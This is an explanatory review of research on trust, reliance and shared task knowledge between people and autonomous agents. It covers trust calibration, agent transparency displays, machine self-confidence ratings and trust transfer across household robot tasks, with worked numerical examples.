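# How knowing what an agent can do affects trust and cooperation between people and AI

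## Trust, reliance and shared knowledge of a task

Human–agent cooperation is a field of research on how people work with machines that act with some independence. In this literature, an agent is a robot or software system that pursues a goal without a person steering each step, such as an autopilot, a warehouse robot, a program that sorts medical images, or a chatbot. Psychologists and engineers developed much of the field's vocabulary while studying pilots, ship crews and plant operators, who monitor automatic equipment and step in when it fails. Researchers who study robots and AI systems have since adopted that vocabulary.

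A person working with an AI agent has to keep deciding how much to leave to it. To decide well, the person needs to know what the agent has noticed, what it does well and badly, and what it is about to do. When person and agent both hold this kind of knowledge about the task and about each other, they have shared task knowledge. Leaving too much or too little to a machine can be harmful, and *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

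### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions matter because someone who can check an answer instantly and effortlessly has little need to trust its source, and it is unclear what trust would mean for someone with nothing to lose.

Other researchers had defined trust as a belief, an intention or a behaviour, which made their findings hard to compare. Lee and See separate these using a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. For example, a pilot believes that an autopilot holds altitude well, feels comfortable leaving the altitude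 to it (trust), intends to switch it on after take-off, and then does so (reliance). People can also rely on a system by not intervening, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did with their navigation system.

People can trust a system without relying on it. An operator may trust the equipment and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour. A radiologist who thinks highly of a diagnostic program may still not rely on it if she trusts her own judgment more.

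An agent's trustworthiness is how much it deserves to be trusted, whatever anyone thinks of it. Lee and See treat it as the machine's real capability and plot a person's trust against it. On the diagonal, trust matches capability. Above the line is over-trust, and below it is what they call distrust and others call under-trust. Raising trust is therefore an improvement only for people below the line, which is easy to forget when a study reports that a design "increased trust".

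### What trust rests on

The most widely used account of why one person trusts another comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, name three grounds for trust. Ability is the set of skills that lets the trusted person have influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much they seem to want to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit to themselves. Integrity means that they appear to keep to principles the trusting person finds acceptable.

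Their example is a young employee looking for a mentor. A senior manager who knows the profession and the company's politics has the ability to help. If the manager's actions have matched their words in the past, the employee will also believe they have integrity. But the employee may not tell this manager about a serious mistake unless the manager also cares about the employee in particular, because even a manager with perfect integrity may use the information for the company's good. A kind mentor who lacks ability is no safer, because they may tell the wrong people and damage the employee's career. Mayer and colleagues expect the importance of each factor to change over time, because people can learn about integrity early, from third parties, while evidence of benevolence builds up only as the relationship develops.

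Ability is also specific to a domain. A company may trust an engineer with a technical analysis but not with a call to an important customer. Similarly, "Do you trust the robot?" is a rather poor question unless it names the task.

It is debatable how much of this applies to machines. Mayer and colleagues wrote about parties whom others see as acting of their own will, and it is odd to speak of a thermostat's goodwill. For automation, Lee and See replace ability with performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably; integrity with process, meaning how it works and whether its methods suit the situation; and benevolence with purpose, meaning what its designers built it for. A user who credits a machine with good purposes is therefore mostly judging the designers' intent. People also infer one of these from another, guessing how a machine works from its results or what results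 to expect from its purpose, and their trust tends to suffer when the guesses conflict with what they see. Trust survives setbacks better when it has more than one basis. A user who knows only that a machine has worked so far has little reason to keep trusting it after its first failure.

Trust is harder to define when machines look and talk like companions. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, a 2025 review, adopts a distinction between performance-based trust, which concerns competence at a task, and relation-based trust, which concerns accepting the robot as a social partner. A robot can earn relation-based trust by being pleasant company, but its pleasantness is not evidence that it can do a task such as fetching the right pills.

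Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. The employee then runs no real risk, so he needs no trust. They also describe a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Because the boss's reaction is perfectly predictable, nobody brings bad news. They suggest that predictability affects cooperation more directly than it affects trust. If they are right, telling people what an agent will do next could help them work with it while leaving their trust unchanged or even lowering it.

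### Shared mental models

A mental model is a person's working understanding of how something behaves and where it fails. Researchers on human teams say that members have a shared mental model when they understand the task, the equipment and one another similarly enough to anticipate what the others will do or need. For example, a theatre nurse may hold out a clamp before the surgeon asks for it, and a surgeon who knows that the nurse is new may name each instrument aloud. Their models need not be identical. The nurse needs to know which step comes next and what it requires, but not how to operate. Shared mental models help most when time is short, because team members who can anticipate one another need to talk less.

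An agent can contribute to a shared model of a task by letting people know what it knows about the situation, what it can and cannot do, and what it intends to do next. Designers often lump these together under transparency, the extent to which a machine lets people see into it. Suppose a robot that carries meals through a hospital knows that the east lift is out of order. A nurse who doesn't know this may wait at that lift. The robot can ride in a lift but cannot open a fire door, and a nurse who doesn't know this may send it down a corridor where a fire door will block it. If the robot is about to turn left at a junction, a nurse who doesn't expect the turn may walk into it.

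These kinds of knowledge can't replace one another. Watching a robot signal every turn doesn't show people whether it can handle fire doors, and a list of its skills doesn't help someone in its path predict where it will go. Intention here means only the next few actions, so it also differs from what Lee and See call purpose. Everyone in the hospital knows that the robot's purpose is to deliver meals, but they still can't tell which way it will turn.

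Research on teams of people and machines has developed in separate strands. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 studies with human participants, selected from roughly 6,000 papers found in an initial search. The earlier surveys it compares include one on shared awareness of the situation, one on shared mental models, and one on self-assessment, meaning an agent's own estimate of how well it will do a task. The reviewed studies concentrated on the middle of a team's life, when members divide up roles and learn to coordinate. Far fewer looked at how teams form or how they improve over the long run.

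An AI agent that hands a job to a person also needs to judge whether the person can do it and whether they will. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, had 54 people collect supermarket products alongside simple software agents in an online grid world, and looked for visible signs of the people's ability, benevolence and integrity. These signs were related to how trustworthy the participants were. But the participants' strategy for playing and how they weighed effort against reward mattered more, and an agent can't easily observe either.

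### Misuse and disuse

The standard terms for relying wrongly on a machine come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. A third term, abuse, is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effects on the people who still work with it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, because people seldom do well at a job made up of whatever tasks the machine could not do.

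According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Suppose that a fault turns up in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and that a detector catches practically every fault but also sounds in 2 of every 100 healthy checks. Over 1,000 checks it sounds about 21 times, and about 20 of those alarms are false. The detector is accurate by most standards, but an operator who learns to ignore it is right about nearly every alarm and will miss the real fault. Parasuraman and Riley attribute this problem to designers who choose the detector's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

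Soldiers have shown both high and low trust in robots. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts. Another robot, SWORD, arrived in the same war zone in 2007, fully operational, but was never used in the field. Technical malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, and soldiers did not trust it to behave safely in danger. Such movements would have to be very rare for soldiers to be right to rely on the robot. Whether they trusted SWORD too little or judged it sensibly therefore depends on how often it malfunctioned, and the usual description of it as a case of disuse seems a little hasty.

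### An aid that is right 80 times in 100

Over-reliance means accepting an agent's wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. A person can make these mistakes even when their trust matches the agent's quality.

A program answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 photographs and gets 80 right. A person who knows this figure but can't tell which answers are wrong accepts 80 at random and rejects the other 20. By the usual measure, this is excellent calibration, the match between how much a person trusts an agent and how well it performs, because the person accepts 80% of the answers and 80% are right. But since the choice is random, the person accepts, on average, 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. That means accepting 16 of the 20 wrong answers and rejecting 16 of the 80 right ones.

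The missing skill is discrimination, which means relying on the agent in the cases where it is right and not in those where it is wrong. Suppose 25 of the 100 pictures are blurred, and the program makes 15 of its 20 errors on them. A second person has learned this and rejects the program's answer whenever the picture is blurred. Since the questions are yes-or-no, rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one. The table compares the first two people with a third who accepts every answer and with a perfect judge.

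| How the person decides | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Final score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, 80 times in 100 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 68 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects the answer on blurred pictures | 75 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Judges every case correctly | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The first and last people accept the same number of answers, but their scores differ by 32 points. Acceptance rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how well someone relies on a machine.

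The well-calibrated person also does worse than someone who accepts every answer. If the program's accuracy is *a* and the person accepts a random share *q* of its answers, the final accuracy is *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). When *a* is 0.8, this equals 0.2 + 0.6*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1, so someone who can't tell good answers from bad does best on these questions by accepting them all. The loss is smaller if the person works out the rejected cases afresh instead of flipping the answers, but random rejection still lowers accuracy unless the person is more accurate than the program on those cases. The result also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If a wrong "yes" can kill someone, accepting everything is a bad policy at 80% accuracy.

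Knowing one thing about the program helped the second person, because it gave them a crude mental model of where the program made errors. They could direct their doubt there without trusting the program more or less overall.

Lee and See use two related terms, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the machine's capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the machine or to a particular moment. The person who distrusts the program only on blurred pictures has highly specific trust, which discrimination requires in practice.

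### Measuring trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Many studies of robots use questions that go back to Bonnie Muir, a psychologist who studied people supervising automated plants. Participants rate how far they can predict the machine's behaviour, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with new situations, and how much they trust it overall. The first three ratings are based on a theory about couples, in which trust grows from predictability to dependability and then to faith. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* reports that Muir tested this theory on automation.

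Researchers can also measure trust by watching what people do. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) lists some behaviours they can count: which tasks a user assigns to the agent, whether the user accepts its plan and follows it through or demands a new one, and whether the user switches the autonomy off and drives by hand. Some researchers also use equations to infer a person's trust from a series of these actions.

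The trust people report in a system often doesn't match how they use it. Israelsen and Ahmed cite experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust without a matching change in their use of the system. This is partly because, as described above, time, effort and self-confidence also affect whether people act on their trust. Trust ratings are also unstable, and two people can behave alike while feeling quite different degrees of trust. General questionnaires about a person's readiness to trust machines are no better at predicting behaviour. Lee and See report a 1993 study by Indramani Singh and colleagues in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation noticed 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. If the scale had identified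 the people likely to misuse automation, the high scorers should have noticed fewer failures than the low scorers.

Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should aim to calibrate behaviour and treat reported trust with suspicion. This is mostly right, because accidents result from what people do. But behaviour can be ambiguous too. A clerk who accepts every suggestion from a program may trust it, may be tired, or may have a manager who times the work. Researchers can't tell which from a log of acceptances, and a clerk who was hurrying for the manager will behave very differently once the manager leaves. The most informative experiments record reported trust, behaviour and whether the machine was right.

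### What makes people trust a robot

Hancock and colleagues made one of the first systematic attempts to quantify the causes of trust in robots, using a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies into average effects. Of 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010, they could use 10 that reported correlations and 11 that compared groups in experiments. They sorted the possible causes into those related to the robot, the person and the environment, and divided the robot-related causes into performance (reliability, false alarms, failures) and attributes (such as nearness, personality and human likeness). In the table, *r* is a correlation with trust, and *d* is the difference between two groups' average trust, in standard deviations. By convention, an *r* of 0.25 or a *d* of 0.5 is a medium effect.

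| Cause | Correlation *r* (number of studies) | Experimental effect *d* (number of studies) |
|---|---|---|
| All causes together | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |
| Robot | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot: performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot: attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| Person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

Performance affects trust most, which is somewhat encouraging because people should base their trust on it. But the evidence is limited. The experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies, though their results are very similar. The figure for human causes also comes from two studies, but one found practically no effect and the other found a large negative one. Hancock and colleagues attribute the weak effect of human causes to a possible shortage of data. They also searched the literature for work on shared mental models and trust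 in robots, and listed the subject among the gaps in what researchers understood.

In the row for attributes, the correlations with trust are close to zero, but in the eight experiments, which included changes to a robot's appearance or manner, trust shifted by nearly half a standard deviation. Designers can apparently raise trust a fair amount through looks and charm, even though these are weak evidence of skill, so the added trust may not match what the robot can do.

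Almost all of these studies measured trust by questionnaire, once, after a single encounter, so the pooled results don't show how trust develops or whether reliance follows it. Hancock and colleagues called for comparisons between people's perceptions of a robot and its real capabilities.

Hancock's group extended the analysis in 2021, in *Evolving Trust in Robots*. The larger literature again supported the three broad categories and showed significant individual causes within each, including the human one. According to the summary in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, robot-related causes still had more effect than human ones, but a person's satisfaction with the interaction now mattered too. The near-zero effect of human causes in 2011 therefore looks like a product of the small sample.

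Later reviews have mostly kept the scheme and added change over time. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) draws on a 2024 review by Campagna and Rehm with the same three groups of causes, and stresses that their combined effect changes as people keep interacting with an agent. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics* (2026) still ranks the robot first, the environment second and the person third, but it takes the ranking from Hancock's work and adds no new measurement.

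Trust between people seems to have different leading causes. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *How and why humans trust*, pooled 338 studies and found that, in experiments, the best predictors of how trustworthy someone seemed were their reputation and the closeness between the two parties. A participant who meets a robot in a laboratory can't rely on either, which may partly explain why the robot's performance matters so much there. Outside the laboratory, machines have reputations too. The 2011 paper mentions military robots that were never taken out of the box, often because they already had a bad reputation.

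## Robots that report their reasoning and their confidence

Designers can have a robot display what it is doing and why, which lets the operator check the reasoning but takes time to read. They can instead have the robot estimate how well it will do and display only the estimate, as a word or a number. An operator can read that at a glance but can't check it. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly with simulated vehicles.

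### Three levels of transparency

Many displays of an agent's reasoning follow a scheme from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, derived it from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which divides a person's grasp of a changing situation into noticing its elements, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. They sort what an operator might need to know about an agent into three levels:

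- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goal and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the agent has taken into account.
- Level 3 is the outcome the agent predicts, with the chance of success and the uncertainty of the prediction.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a display built on this scheme for a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. The display shows the robot's location and remaining resources (level 1), the factor that currently most influences its choices, such as saving time (level 2), and its prediction of the resources it will use on the way (level 3). A robot's next action therefore falls under level 1, while its abilities fall mostly under level 3, where designers can also show its past errors.

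An operator doesn't always need all three levels, and one who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Chen and colleagues also warn against expecting transparency to raise trust, since an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. A good display should help operators tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so experimenters have to count responses to each kind separately.

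### Choosing between an agent's plans

Mercado and colleagues did count them separately in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). College students played an operator who sends unmanned vehicles on missions to defend a base. For each mission, a planning agent recommended a first and a second plan, and the student either accepted the first or switched to the second.

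Each student worked through three blocks of eight missions. In one block, the display showed only the agent's basic plan. In another, it also showed the agent's reasons, such as the speed and capabilities of each vehicle. In the remaining block, it showed the plan, the reasons and what the agent was unsure of, for example how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

In each block, the agent was right five times and wrong three times. Its errors came from outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. The students received messages with this kind of information, so they could catch the errors.

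*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports how often they did. In the table, the plan-only rates are calculated from the differences given in the paper, and the last two columns from the fact that the agent was right five times in eight.

| What the display showed | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | All recommendations accepted | Recommendations judged correctly |
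|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 63% | 86% |

The students accepted close to two-thirds of the recommendations whatever the display showed, and 62.5% of the recommendations were right. Their overall acceptance rate was therefore well calibrated from the start, and the extra information barely changed it. But with that information, they were much better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They did only about 6 percentage points better than someone who accepted everything when they saw the plan alone, and about 24 points better with the fullest display.

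The agent's reasons helped the students both to accept good plans and to reject bad ones, while the information about uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting bad ones. The reasons may have helped with both because they show which constraints the agent has considered, which a plan alone does not. If the agent has chosen a vehicle for its speed, and the operator knows from a message that the commander cares more about staying hidden, the operator can see what has gone wrong.

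Having more to read did not slow the students' decisions or increase the workload they reported. They trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, but their trust in how it analysed information did not change. The agent was equally accurate in all three blocks, so the extra trust can't have reflected greater accuracy. It may still have been reasonable, because an agent is easier to use safely when it shows its uncertainty, even if it is no more accurate.

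Kimberly Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface and separated the predicted outcome from the uncertainty. Participants again did best when the interface showed everything, but this time they took longer to respond, so showing everything doesn't reliably save time and may even slow people down. Bhaskara adds that participants in the replication rated the display with uncertainty as the least usable, although the early report of that result gave no significance test.

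### When reasons make wrong advice convincing

Explanations can also persuade people to accept bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from AI systems that were about as accurate as the people themselves. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. If this holds generally, explanations persuade people without helping them judge whether the advice is right.

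In Mercado and colleagues' study, students did catch more errors when they saw more information. They accepted about 45% of the wrong recommendations when they saw only the plan and 19% when they saw everything. The tasks may account for the difference from Bansal's result, because an explanation is of limited use for catching errors if the reader has nothing to compare it with. Mercado's students had received messages that could expose a gap in the agent's reasoning, whereas Bansal's participants had only the same text as the AI system.

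A series of experiments by Julia Wright and colleagues complicates that account. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third also saw the reason and how old the information was. In the first experiment, participants knew about conditions on the original route but not on the alternative.

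Bhaskara reports that the people who saw only the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than either of the other groups. They did not reject more right ones, so the reason had not simply made them more suspicious. Adding the age of the report undid the benefit. After an hour, the fog might have cleared or spread, and participants had no good way to tell which. The people who saw only the reason performed best but tended to report the least trust, so a designer who chose between the three displays by trust ratings would have rejected the best one.

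In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons no longer helped overall, so having something to check a reason against is not enough. Participants may have been able to choose for themselves with that information. Individual differences also mattered more in this experiment. When reasons were shown, participants who scored low on a complacency questionnaire did better than those who scored high. This is what one would expect from such a questionnaire, unlike the 1993 finding that high scorers noticed more of a machine's failures.

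Bansal and colleagues' objection is a good reason not to assume that explanations help, but not a reason to leave them out. Designers have to test each explanation on cases where the advice is wrong. The harm from a persuasive explanation also depends on how often the agent is wrong. An explanation that makes people accept everything does little damage when the agent is right 99 times in 100, but a lot when it is right five times in eight.

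### What reviews of transparency found

Bhaskara's review covered five studies, including the two with unmanned vehicles and the convoy experiments. People generally made better decisions when the agent gave its reasons, while further detail helped in some studies and harmed in others. In a study of the robotic mule, people understood the robot better when the display included predicted outcomes, but adding information about uncertainty didn't improve their understanding further. The effects on trust were inconsistent. Trust rose with uncertainty information in Mercado's experiment, but not in the experiment with the mule.

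*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a larger review, covered 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, about half of them military. It looked at the direction of the results without pooling the effects, so it gives no overall size for the benefit. On the whole, transparency helped people who had to respond to an agent's proposals or supervise an agent and step in. The evidence for a benefit was weaker for people who only watched. Only two of the experiments recorded a rise in mental workload, which is somewhat surprising because the fuller displays give people more to read.

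The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* is an exception, with licensed operating crews working in full simulators of nuclear control rooms. In two experiments, the researchers made individual pieces of automatic equipment more transparent, partly by showing the equipment's activity beside the component it controlled. Operators responded faster to faults and found the work less complex.

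In the third experiment, a single automatic system ran procedures across the whole plant, and separate displays showed its activities. Van de Merwe and colleagues report no clear benefit, and operators noticed fewer abnormal readings in the plant. Perhaps the crews watched those displays instead of the plant. If so, the placement of the information matters as much as its content, and designers can't assume that what helps with one valve will help with a whole power station.

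Two other studies looked at how transparency and performance affect trust. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust Across Multiple Timescales in Collaborative Human-Human-Agent Triads* summarises an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust that came mainly from the swarm's reliability led people to rely on it more, while trust that came from transparency led to more correct rejections. This fits the table above, where correct rejections rose far more than acceptance did. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) found that a robot's success or failure affected trust to a similar extent whatever its level of transparency.

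### Turning simulated runs into a confidence rating

An operator watching six vehicles may have no time to read each robot's reasons. A robot can instead give a short rating of how well it is likely to do. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder and elsewhere have worked out how a robot can calculate this rating, which they call machine self-confidence. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the method.

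It applies most directly to a robot that plans with a Markov decision process. This model lists the situations the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and the reward or penalty that follows. The robot uses the model to work out a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. It then simulates the task many times under that policy and adds up the reward from each run.

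Someone must also set a threshold, the lowest total reward that counts as acceptable. Let *G* be the average amount by which runs exceed the threshold, counting runs below it as zero. Let *L* be the average amount by which runs fall short, counting runs above it as zero. In its simplest form the confidence score is

*C* = (*G* − *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

The score is 1 if every run beats the threshold, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if gains and shortfalls balance.

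In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) applied this idea to a simulated robot that crosses a grid. The robot loses 1 point for each move, gains 100 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for driving into a crater, which ends the run. It simulates each route 100 times, and the threshold is zero. The score is then converted to one of five labels: "very bad" below −0.75, "bad" up to −0.25, "fair" up to 0.25, "good" up to 0.75 and "very good" above that.

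Suppose every successful run takes 40 moves and totals 60 points, and every failed run ends in a crater after 20 moves and totals −120. If 80 of the 100 runs succeed, *G* is 0.8 × 60 = 48 and *L* is 0.2 × 120 = 24. The score is 24/72, or about 0.33, and the label is "good". The table repeats the calculation for other success rates.

| Runs that reach the goal (of 100) | *G* | *L* | *C* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
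| 95 | 57 | 6 | 0.81 | very good |
| 80 | 48 | 24 | 0.33 | good |
| 60 | 36 | 48 | −0.14 | fair |
| 50 | 30 | 60 | −0.33 | bad |
| 20 | 12 | 96 | −0.78 | very bad |

The score weighs penalties against rewards, so it is not a probability of success. A robot that succeeds half the time gets the label "bad" because the penalty for a crater is twice the reward for the goal. This is a sensible way to treat risk, but an operator who reads "fair" as a fifty-fifty chance will be wrong.

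The equation printed in Conlon and colleagues' paper is slightly different and can't work, because it leaves shortfalls as negative numbers. With a threshold of zero, the ratio of gains to shortfalls can then never be positive, and the next step turns that ratio into a score between 0 and 1. A robot that was certain to hit a crater would score 0 and get the label "fair". Participants saw "bad" and "very bad" from robots that calculated their ratings, so the software presumably used a correct version of the equation.

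Even the correct formula loses information. A robot that wins or loses 1 point with equal probability scores 0, and so does one that wins or loses 100. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a moderately positive score could mean that the robot will probably gain a little but has a remote chance of a large loss, or that it will probably lose a little but has a small chance of a huge gain. Most operators would want to know which. A second number for the worst likely outcome would help, though it would make the report somewhat less simple.

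The score also depends on the task and the threshold. In one example, a delivery truck has to reach its destination without being caught by a motorcycle gang. On a map with no escape route, the truck scores −1 even though its policy is the best possible. Low confidence there means the job is too hard, and a better planner would not help.

### Testing the ratings on operators

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant had to get the robot across the grid, and could switch between driving it by hand and letting it drive itself. They could also abort a run at any time. The map showed obstacles near the robot and in areas it had already explored, and left the rest dark. Besides craters, the grid contained debris, which knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself.

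The experiment varied three things:

- Some participants had a robot that followed its policy. Others had one that chose a random direction about half the time.
- Some saw ratings that the robot had calculated. Others saw labels that the software picked at random. Nobody knew which they had.
- Every participant also did some runs with no rating at all, for comparison.

Each run started with 5 bonus points. Participants lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort, and a tenth of a point for each move they made by hand. So the payment scheme rewarded them for letting the robot drive when it could succeed and for stopping it when it couldn't.

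Calculated ratings led to fewer failures than no rating, but also to more aborted runs, so at least some of the reduction probably came from people giving up on runs that would have ended in a crater. That is still an improvement, because an abort is less harmful than a crash and, in the field, saves the robot. But it is different from reaching the goal more often, and the phrase "performance improvements" in the paper's abstract covers both.

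It is harder to tell whether people aborted too often. A run left to the robot earns 5 points if it succeeds, while an immediate abort leaves 2, so letting the robot drive has the higher expected score whenever its chance of success is above 40%. In the worked example, a robot with a 50% chance of success is labeled "bad", so a participant who took that label seriously and aborted every such run would lose points. The method is meant to let the user choose the threshold, and zero reward was not necessarily the right one for these participants.

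Conlon and colleagues measured reliance by subtracting the person's moves from the robot's moves and dividing by the total. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person 10, the result is 0.5. People left more of the driving to the robot when the label was "good" or "very good" than when it was "bad" or "very bad", but they did much the same when the labels were random. The effect on reliance therefore shows only that people read the labels and acted on them. The fall in failures is the evidence that the calculation behind the labels has some value.

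Seeing calculated ratings hardly changed people's stated trust. People who saw them judged the robot slightly more capable and reliable than people who saw no ratings, but neither difference was statistically significant. By contrast, people with the good driver rated their robot about one standard deviation higher than people with the erratic one. This agrees with Hancock and colleagues' finding that a robot's performance affects trust more than its other features do.

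Conlon and colleagues suggest that their questionnaire partly explains the result, because participants may have rated only the robot's driving and not its ability to assess itself. A simpler explanation is that accurate ratings should raise trust on easy routes and lower it on hard ones, so there is no reason to expect the average to go up. A questionnaire after every run could have tested this, but participants answered one only after each group of four runs.

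The study has two other weaknesses. The significance tests treat 1,237 runs as independent although only 155 people produced them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Also, according to the paper's description of the calculation, the robot simulated its policy without the random moves that the erratic driver made. If the software did this, the erratic robots' calculated ratings were too optimistic, and some participants with "informed" ratings received inaccurate information.

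An earlier and larger experiment gave similar results. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises a study in which 255 people each decided 40 times whether to send out the delivery truck. Some saw a rating of the likely outcome, some a rating of how good the truck's planning method was, and some both. Scores rose strongly in all three groups, while the effect on stated trust was weaker and the time people took barely changed. In both experiments, the ratings changed what people did more than what they said about trust. In Mary Dzindolet's experiments, by contrast, feedback raised stated trust but did not change behaviour to match. One possible reason is that a rating for the next run bears directly on the next decision, while feedback about a system's performance so far leaves people to work out what it means for the current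 case.

The most worrying result in this work is that participants were willing to follow random labels. They saw labels on only about four runs, so they had little chance to discover that the labels were useless, and the labels gave no reasons that they could check. People face a similar difficulty when a chatbot states how sure it is. An operator who works with the same robot for months could compare its labels with its results, and a manufacturer could do so before selling the robot.

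Such a comparison would also catch errors that the robot can't find by simulation. The robot uses the same model to plan a route and to predict how the route will turn out, so if a crater is missing from the model, the robot will report "very good" confidence and drive into it. Israelsen and colleagues want the robot to also rate the quality of its model, its understanding of the user's wishes and its past performance. They propose five ratings in all and have worked out detailed methods for two, the likely outcome and the quality of the planning method, but both methods assume the model is accurate. Conlon and colleagues note that a rating can also go out of date during a long task, because the robot calculates it before setting off.

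## A household robot: judging untried skills from observed ones

An operator can compare a robot's ratings with its results only if the robot keeps doing the same kind of job, but a household robot may get a new job every day. Someone who has watched it carry a plastic cup has to judge whether it can carry a glass one or find its way through a room full of guests. Nobody can test every task in advance, so people infer what the robot can do from the few things they have seen it do.

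### From a bottle to a can

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019, first presented in 2018), Soh, Xie and colleagues studied this inference with 32 people. In a laboratory furnished like a studio flat, a one-armed robot did two kinds of household task. It picked up and placed objects, such as a lemon or a can of chips, and it navigated the room, sometimes with people moving about.

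Participants first sorted 12 tasks by category and difficulty. Each then watched the robot attempt two tasks of the same category and difficulty. The researchers had programmed it to either succeed at both or fail at both. The failures were mild, with the robot missing the object it was reaching for or driving to the wrong place.

Before and after the demonstrations, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the robot to succeed at three other tasks. Afterwards, their trust in the robot to do an unseen task of the same category, such as handling a can after they had watched it handle a bottle, differed from their trust in it to do the observed task by 0.28 points on average. The difference was 1.78 points for a task in the other category, such as finding the door. The same experiment with a simulated self-driving car, which parked and drove through junctions, gave a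 similar pattern.

Ratings also changed more for unseen tasks in the same category than for unseen tasks in the other category. Soh and colleagues conclude that some trust also transfers between categories, but their test is weak. They measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, so a rating that moved by a point for no reason still counted. The average could have been zero only if nobody had changed any rating.

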